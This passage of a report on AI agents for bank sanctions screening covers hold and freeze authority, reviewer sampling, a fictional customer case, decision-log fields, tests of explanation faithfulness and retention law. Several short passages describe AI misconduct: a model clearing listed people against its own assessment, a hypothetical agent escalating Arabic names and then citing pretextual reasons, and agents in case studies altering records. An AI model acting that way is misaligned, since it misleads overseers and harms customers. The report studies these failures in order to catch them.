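| Clear | The agent, if ordinary code finds that a reliable birth date or lifelong identity number conflicts; otherwise a person | One hour for a payment; one working day for a customer | The alert stays open and goes to another reviewer | Reopen the alert, check payments made since and report any breach |
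| Hold | The agent, on a recorded legal ground | Four hours if it affects wages, rent or a joint holder; otherwise 24 hours, or any shorter legal limit | A possible sanctions match stays on hold and goes to the on-call manager; a fraud hold ends at its legal limit | Release |
| Freeze on full identifiers | The agent, under a standing rule | At once; a person confirms within four hours | The freeze stays and the on-call manager takes the case | Release, and correct any report to the authorities |
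| Freeze on a partial match | A level-2 reviewer; the agent can only place a hold | The time limit of the hold | The hold continues, but never turns into a freeze by itself | Release, and correct any report |
| Freeze under an emergency order | A senior reviewer with legal advice; the agent checks only names that the authorities supply | Whatever the order sets; otherwise the same day | The on-call lawyer takes the case; the agent does not look for more people | Release when the order ends, a ruling takes effect or the customer no longer fits the order |
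| Close | Two people, one of them new to the case | None, apart from the legal notice period | The account stays open | Withdraw the notice or reopen the account |
| Release | One person for a hold, two for a freeze | One hour after the missing fact arrives | The case goes to a more senior person every hour | Hold what is left; money already paid out may be gone |

For an emergency order, the reviewer still has to apply the tests of power, sender, target and scope.

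The hardest case is a possible sanctions match that nobody reviews in time. If the hold ended automatically, the bank could pay a designated person and would be strictly liable, but letting it continue would turn a short check into an indefinite freeze that nobody had decided on. The bank therefore has to make sure that someone reviews the match in time. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time people, which a bank that moves money around the clock can afford. Small banks could share a review service.

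A time limit on a hold is useful even though it does not release the money. Once the limit passes, a named manager has to justify the hold or end it, and the bank can count how often holds reach that point.

### Sampling, speed limits and priority

People should check a sample of the alerts that the agent clears, but a purely random sample will find few missed matches. In the earlier example, a second-stage reviewer cleared about 4,750 innocent customers and, on average, 0.4 listed ones, or roughly one wrong clearance in 12,000. A reviewer who rechecked 5 percent of the clearances would have a 5 percent chance of including any particular error.

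Random samples are better at finding mistakes in procedure than at finding sanctioned people the agent wrongly cleared. The models in Huyut's test misjudged the birth date in about 1.6 percent of alerts, so a sample of 200 would contain about three such mistakes. To find missed people, the bank should sample more heavily from the cases where they are most likely to occur, which are those with near-identical names, small date discrepancies, names converted from another script, or a reason from the agent that does not fit its decision. Sampling cannot satisfy Article 76(5) where that article requires a person, because the clearances outside the sample are still not human decisions.

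The agent should have an hourly limit on freezes in addition to the limit per list update. A limit per update catches a wrong file, but it would miss a faulty rule that freezes three innocent customers after each of twenty updates. If full matches arrive independently and average one an hour during a busy period, the chance of more than five in an hour is about 0.06 percent, so a sixth freeze within an hour is a good reason to stop and call someone.

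A surge can also be real, as in 2022, when the UK added many Russian names to its list. If the agent did nothing after the fifth freeze, designated people could move their money. It could instead place a 15-minute hold on outgoing payments from the remaining matched accounts while a person checks the update. The bank should set a separate limit on holds, because otherwise an agent that had reached its limit on freezes could keep stopping accounts by placing holds on them.

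Once a hold is in place, the money can't leave, so delays in review mostly hurt customers who are probably innocent. The bank should therefore start with people whose rent, wages or medicine depend on the held account, and with joint holders who have no other account, rather than with the likeliest true matches. It can reasonably rank these customers by how soon their next essential payment is due.

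A priority case is reviewed earlier, but the hold still applies. If the customer is a designated person, a rent payment may breach sanctions unless a licence or exemption covers it. If the hold is for suspected stolen money, the bank can often let the wages through.

### Samir Hadad's Friday evening

Samir Hadad, a fictional hospital porter in Leeds, shares a bank account with his wife, Nadia. His wages arrive on Friday afternoon, and the rent goes out on Monday morning. At 18:10 on Friday, the UK adds a Samir Haddad, born in Homs in 1991, to its sanctions list. The entry gives no day or month of birth and no passport number, but it lists him as having run a company in Damascus from 2015 to 2024.

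Hadad was also born in 1991. His name scores 96 on the token-set measure, above the bank's threshold of 85. The bank has records of his address, his British nationality and eight years of payments, but no copy of his passport.

1. At 18:12 the agent compares the records. It cannot clear the alert, because the birth years agree and a difference in nationality is not enough. It cannot freeze the account either, because only the name and the year point to Hadad. It places a hold on the joint account, records a possible sanctions match as the ground and names the missing fact, his place of birth. It leaves Nadia's own savings account alone.
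2. At 18:13 it asks both of them, in the banking app, for a photo of his passport. It can say why, since the list is public and the bank has filed no suspicious activity report.
3. The wages, the rent and the joint holder put the case at the front of the queue, with a limit of four hours. At 18:20 the on-call reviewer reads the list entry and the account history before opening the agent's note. A hospital in Leeds has paid Hadad every month since 2018, which is hard to reconcile with running a company in Damascus.
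4. At 19:05 Nadia, whose card has just failed at a supermarket, sends the photo. It gives his place of birth as Bradford.
5. The reviewer checks the passport for signs of forgery, clears the alert and releases the hold at 19:25, after 73 minutes.

If Nadia had not seen the message, the case would have gone to the on-call manager at 22:12. The manager could reasonably have cleared it based on the wage payments and the listed man's career. If the entry had not included his work, the manager would have had much less evidence, and the hold might have lasted until one of the couple replied. The bank could only have kept trying to reach them, by telephone as well as in the app.

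If the passport had shown Homs and the reviewer had found nothing else to distinguish the two men, the bank would have had to contact OFSI and keep the money where it was. A confirmed match would have meant a freeze, and the couple would have needed to know that evening how to apply for a licence to pay the rent.

At a bank whose reviewers work only on weekdays, nobody would have opened the case until nine on Monday, almost 63 hours after the list changed, and the rent payment would already have bounced.

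Before closing the case, the reviewer adds Hadad's passport number and place of birth to his record and links the clearance to this one list entry. The agent lacked those details on Friday, but will have them the next time the UK amends the entry.

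## What the agent should record and explain

If Samir Hadad and his wife complain on Monday about her failed card, the bank will have to show what it did between 18:12 and 19:25 on Friday, and why. It will need three different things, which are easy to mix up because a language model can write all of them:

- A log of events lists each action and its time. The agent placed a hold at 18:12, and the reviewer released it at 19:25.
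- The stated reasons are what the model wrote to justify its decision, for example that the birth years agree and that a difference in nationality is not enough to clear the alert.
- An explanation for the customer tells Hadad what the bank stopped, why, and what he can send to get his account back.

### Why a stated reason proves little

A language model explains a decision by producing text that plausibly follows from what it has read, so the reason it gives may not describe what led to the decision. One of Huyut's models, for example, cleared 17 listed people against its own assessment of their names and birth dates.

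Ordinary code can catch a stated reason that contradicts the agent's decision. It is harder to notice a problem when the two agree but something else produced both. Suppose an agent tends to escalate customers with Arabic names, then finds a detail to cite, such as a missing middle name. Each reason would be true and look sufficient. The bank would discover the pattern only if it gave the agent the same details under a different name and saw the decision change.

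A bank needs several checks on the reason an agent gives for a decision. Code can test whether the decision follows from the stated assessments, and whether the dates and amounts in the reason match the records. The bank can also rerun the case with one important fact changed to test whether that fact affected the decision. Changing an unimportant fact instead may reveal an influence that the reason left out.

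### Reasons that must cite their evidence

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built most of these checks into one system. It recommends whether to dismiss a transaction monitoring alert, keep watching the customer or escalate, and it works in five steps:

1. Software collects evidence: the bank's policies, descriptions of known laundering patterns, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, the transactions, and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier, a date and a label for who may see it. The software discards anything off limits or out of date, ranks the rest by relevance and takes a fixed number of items of each type.
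2. The language model receives only this bundle. It returns a recommendation, its confidence, a reason and suggested next steps. Every paragraph of the reason must cite an item by its identifier. The model must also list contrary or missing evidence separately from the evidence that supports its recommendation.
3. A checking program confirms that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates agree with them. If something is wrong, it tells the model what to fix and asks for a new answer.
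4. The model proposes small changes to the facts that should reverse its recommendation, such as removing a payment link to one risky company. A separate set of rules or a simple scoring model has to confirm that the change matters. The language model then runs again on the altered facts, and its reason and citations should change to match.
5. The system removes an item that the reason relied on and runs the model once more. If the model still cites the missing item, or its answer doesn't respond to the loss, the citation was only decoration.

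Banks rarely release real alerts, so Torres and colleagues used synthetic ones. Their main dataset has over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts. It came from a statistical model fitted to confidential data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They also used AMLSim, which simulates transactions and inserts laundering patterns among them.

| Measure | Model alone | With evidence retrieval | With retrieval and one-fact tests |
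|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity: share of citations that point to a real item | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support: share of sentences whose cited items contain the facts stated | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual faithfulness: rate of correct responses when a key item disappears | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Rate of wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Rate of invented policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
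| Share of suspicious alerts escalated | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement in citations, partly because the model alone had little to cite. The one-fact tests add more to faithfulness. Some of that gain may arise only because the full system filters its explanations with tests much like the one that measures faithfulness.

At a citation validity of 0.98, a record with ten citations has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one invented citation, if errors are independent. Code can check perfectly whether an identifier exists, so a bank could send any record that still fails this check to a person. The evidence support score can overstate how well a record is supported, because a cited item can contain the right amount without supporting the conclusion. A faithfulness of 0.76 means that the model responded wrongly in about a quarter of the removal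 tests.

A well-documented decision can also be wrong. The full system missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than a crude threshold rule did, though the rule raised far more false alarms. Torres and colleagues wrote the policy documents and generated the case notes for the tests, and a bank's real files would be messier. They don't name the language models they used. The figures are decent evidence that the full design beats a model working alone, but a bank shouldn't expect the same rates.

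The one-fact test is easy to apply to sanctions alerts. If Hadad's passport listed Homs instead of Bradford, the agent's recommendation should change from clearing him to escalating. The recommendation should stay the same if his wife's card had failed at a petrol station instead of a supermarket, or if the bank replaced both names with an equally similar English pair, such as Stephen Marlow and Steven Marlowe.

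Each test requires running the model again, so Torres and colleagues suggest using the full procedure only for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. For sanctions screening, a bank should also run it on a sample of the alerts the agent recommends clearing.

### The fields of a decision log

A decision log is good enough if someone who has never spoken to the agent or the reviewer can check the decision from the log and the bank's archive. No rule prescribes a full set of fields. The fields below are a recommendation, filled in for Hadad's case with an invented date and version numbers.

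| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 4471; joint account of customer 20815 and his wife | Software |
| List version | UK Sanctions List, update of Friday 6 November 2026, 18:10; identifier of the Samir Haddad entry | Software |
| Match score | 96 on token-set similarity; threshold 85 | Software |
| Policy and model | Screening policy 12; agent 3.4; name and exact version of the language model | Software |
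| Evidence seen | List entry, customer file, eight years of payments; no passport copy on file | Software |
| Assessment of name | Spelling variant | Model |
| Assessment of birth date | Year agrees; list gives no day or month | Code |
| Assessment of nationality | Differs; not enough to clear | Code |
| Missing fact | Place of birth | Model |
| Agent's decision | 18:12, hold on the joint account only; manager takes over at 22:12 | Software |
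| Legal power | Possible match under the UK asset freeze; regulation cited in the list entry | Software, from the bank's register |
| Notice | 18:13, message to both holders, full text attached | Software |
| Reviewer's first view | 18:27, before opening the agent's note: probably not the listed man, because a Leeds hospital has paid him monthly since 2018 | Reviewer |
| New evidence | 19:05, photo of passport; born in Bradford | Software |
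| Final decision and approver | 19:25, clear; listed man born in Homs, no sign of forgery; reviewer's name | Reviewer |
| Release | 19:25; message to both holders at 19:26; 73 minutes on hold | Software |
| Changes to the file | Passport number and place of birth added; clearance covers this list entry only | Reviewer |

The last column matters because a timestamp written by the model would be another claim to check. Recording each assessment separately from the decision lets code compare them. Recording the list version and requiring a link to the current entry guard against mistakes like the one at Bank of Scotland, where a reviewer wrongly noted a delisting.

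The bank should also store exactly what the model received and returned, because rerunning the case may give a different answer. Huyut used a fixed random seed and the settings that make the output vary least, but warns that the provider can change the model version it serves.

These records take up little space. At five kilobytes of text per alert, a bank with 5,000 alerts a day would collect about 90 gigabytes in ten years, which fits on many phones. Passport photos would add more, but few alerts need one.

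### How long the bank must keep it

US sanctions law sets the longest record-keeping period. Since 12 March 2025, banks have had to keep records for ten years instead of five, a change made final by OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025). Congress had already doubled the time limit for bringing sanctions cases to ten years, so a bank that deleted its records after five could have faced a penalty in year eight with no evidence of what it had checked. Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement for Economic Sanctions Compliance to 10 Years* quotes the duty to keep "a full and accurate record" of every transaction subject to US sanctions regulations. For blocked property, the ten years start when the bank unblocks it.

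A payment to an innocent person whose name resembled one on a list may fall outside the ten-year recordkeeping duty. But the bank doesn't know which of its clearances were mistakes, so it should keep the log of all of them for ten years where privacy law allows. Naik and colleagues note that US banks keep the supporting documents for suspicious activity reports for at least five years.

Under EU money-laundering rules, banks must generally keep customer and transaction records for five years after the relationship ends and then delete the personal data. The anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from 10 July 2027 is more explicit about decisions. The European Union's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024) requires banks to keep their assessment of a suspicion, with the information they considered and the result, even if they filed no report. An agent must therefore keep a record even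 when it dismisses a suspicion. The European Union's *Article 78 Provision of records to competent authorities* (2024) requires banks to have systems that let them answer the authorities' enquiries "fully and speedily".

US and EU retention periods can conflict. Suppose a customer of a French bank makes a dollar payment covered by US sanctions rules in November 2026 and closes the account a year later. The bank would have to delete the record in November 2032 under the EU rule but keep it until November 2036 under the US rule. When a commenter raised this problem during the rulemaking, OFAC acknowledged the "potential tension" and replied that its enforcement guidelines already take conflicts of law into account. That may reduce a penalty, but it is not an exemption. The bank can reduce the conflict by keeping only what the US rule requires during the extra four years, though it would still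 need a legal ground in Europe for doing so.

### Does the EU AI Act require logs?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The organisation using such a system must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Under amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. They will cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

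Most agents that handle sanctions and money-laundering alerts will probably stay outside these duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place anti-money-laundering systems outside the credit-scoring category unless they are both linked to a credit assessment and intended for it. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* gives the same interpretation of the draft. The same reasoning should apply to sanctions screening, which also doesn't assess anyone's ability to repay. But the draft is not binding, and the final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

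The Act will require automatic logs for a system that scores customers for an overdraft but not for an agent that can freeze the whole account, even though the Commission's draft counts a bank account as an essential service. A bank should keep automatic logs for both. It should also avoid casually reusing a money-laundering score in lending, because that could make the monitoring system high-risk.

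### What the customer may know

A bank can usually explain a sanctions hold because the list is public, but it has less freedom to explain a hold based on suspicion. The European Union's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) forbids telling the customer that the bank has filed or will file a report, or that it is assessing or has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion. An agent that told a customer "we are checking your payments for money laundering" would break this rule even if the check found nothing.

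The conflict between explaining and tipping off becomes manageable if the bank produces a separate record for each reader.

| Reader | What the record contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | What the bank stopped, the reason if the law allows it, what to send, and how to object | Any report or assessment of suspicion; other people's data |
| Auditor | The decision log, the test results, and cases where the reviewer and the agent disagreed | Confidential reports the auditor has no right to see |
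| Authority | The facts its rule requires, such as the property and legal power, or the grounds for suspicion | The model's guesses; unrelated customers |

All three versions should draw on the same decision log so that they can't contradict each other. The customer's version may omit facts but must never make a false claim, such as blaming a "technical fault" that did not happen.

The agent that writes to customers should receive only the fields that the bank may disclose. A model that never receives a suspicious activity report can't reveal it, however cleverly a customer asks. Torres and colleagues apply the same principle by removing restricted evidence before the model runs. Ordinary code can check the type of hold to determine whether the message may include a reason.

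Whatever the ground, the bank can practically always tell the customer:

- that it has stopped a payment or restricted an account, and which one
- what still works, such as another account or a card
- how to complain, and whom to contact about urgent living costs
- when the customer will next hear from the bank, even if only to learn that nothing has changed.

These facts reveal little that the customer can't already see. Withholding the reason for a hold can also tip the customer off, which is harder to avoid. Suppose a British bank places 200 holds a month for reasons other than sanctions, and 20 of them follow a suspicious activity report. If the bank explains the other 180 immediately, the 20 customers who get no reason can guess why. If all 200 customers first receive the same neutral message, only one in ten of those who receive it has a report against them. The bank must still explain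 ordinary fraud holds soon afterwards, so the neutral message only delays the inference.

Suppose the bank had also filed a report about Hadad and was waiting for consent to release his money. It could explain the name match at 18:13, but the account would stay on hold even after his passport had resolved the match, and he would ask why. The bank could tell him that the name check was over and that a restriction remained, but it could not keep citing the sanctions list, because that would be a lie.

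One-fact tests need particular care because they reveal which details would change a decision. Torres and colleagues want only authorised analysts to see them. If the bank tells a suspected launderer that two fewer cash deposits would have avoided the alert, it shows them how to avoid the next one. Hadad, however, needs to know that a passport will help. The bank can ask for it without saying that it is looking for a birthplace other than Homs, though anyone can look up the listed person's birthplace on the sanctions list.

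### Protecting the log and the people in it

Employees at JPMorgan Chase and agents in Anthropic's case studies have altered records, so neither an agent nor its manager should be able to edit a decision log. To correct a mistake, they should add a new entry that refers to the old one.

A bank can make secret edits detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text and that changes completely if a single letter does. Huyut used hashes to seal the study's hypotheses before running the models. In a log, each fingerprint also includes the previous one:

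fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Anyone who changes an old entry has to recalculate every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, so the bank should send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. The method shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the auditor received the fingerprint, not that the entry was accurate when it was recorded.

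The chain of fingerprints also has to stay intact when the bank deletes a customer's personal data. The bank can do this by storing the data separately and keeping only the fingerprints in the chain. A fingerprint of a birth date alone would be easy to reverse, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The software should add a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the data.

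Naik and colleagues protect privacy at an earlier stage, with software that masks names and other sensitive details before the text goes to an outside language model, then restores them in the draft for the investigator. This works for describing a pattern of payments, but not for sanctions matching, where the model has to compare names. For that, a bank can run the model on its own machines, or send an outside model only the name, birth date and list entry, without the account history.

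A later agent can also treat customers unfairly if it uses old alerts in the log as evidence against them. Few customers request their own file, as Nigel Farage did, so most would not know that an old alert was still counting against them. If the bank once mistook Hadad for somebody else, that mistake should not raise the risk score an agent finds in his file next year.
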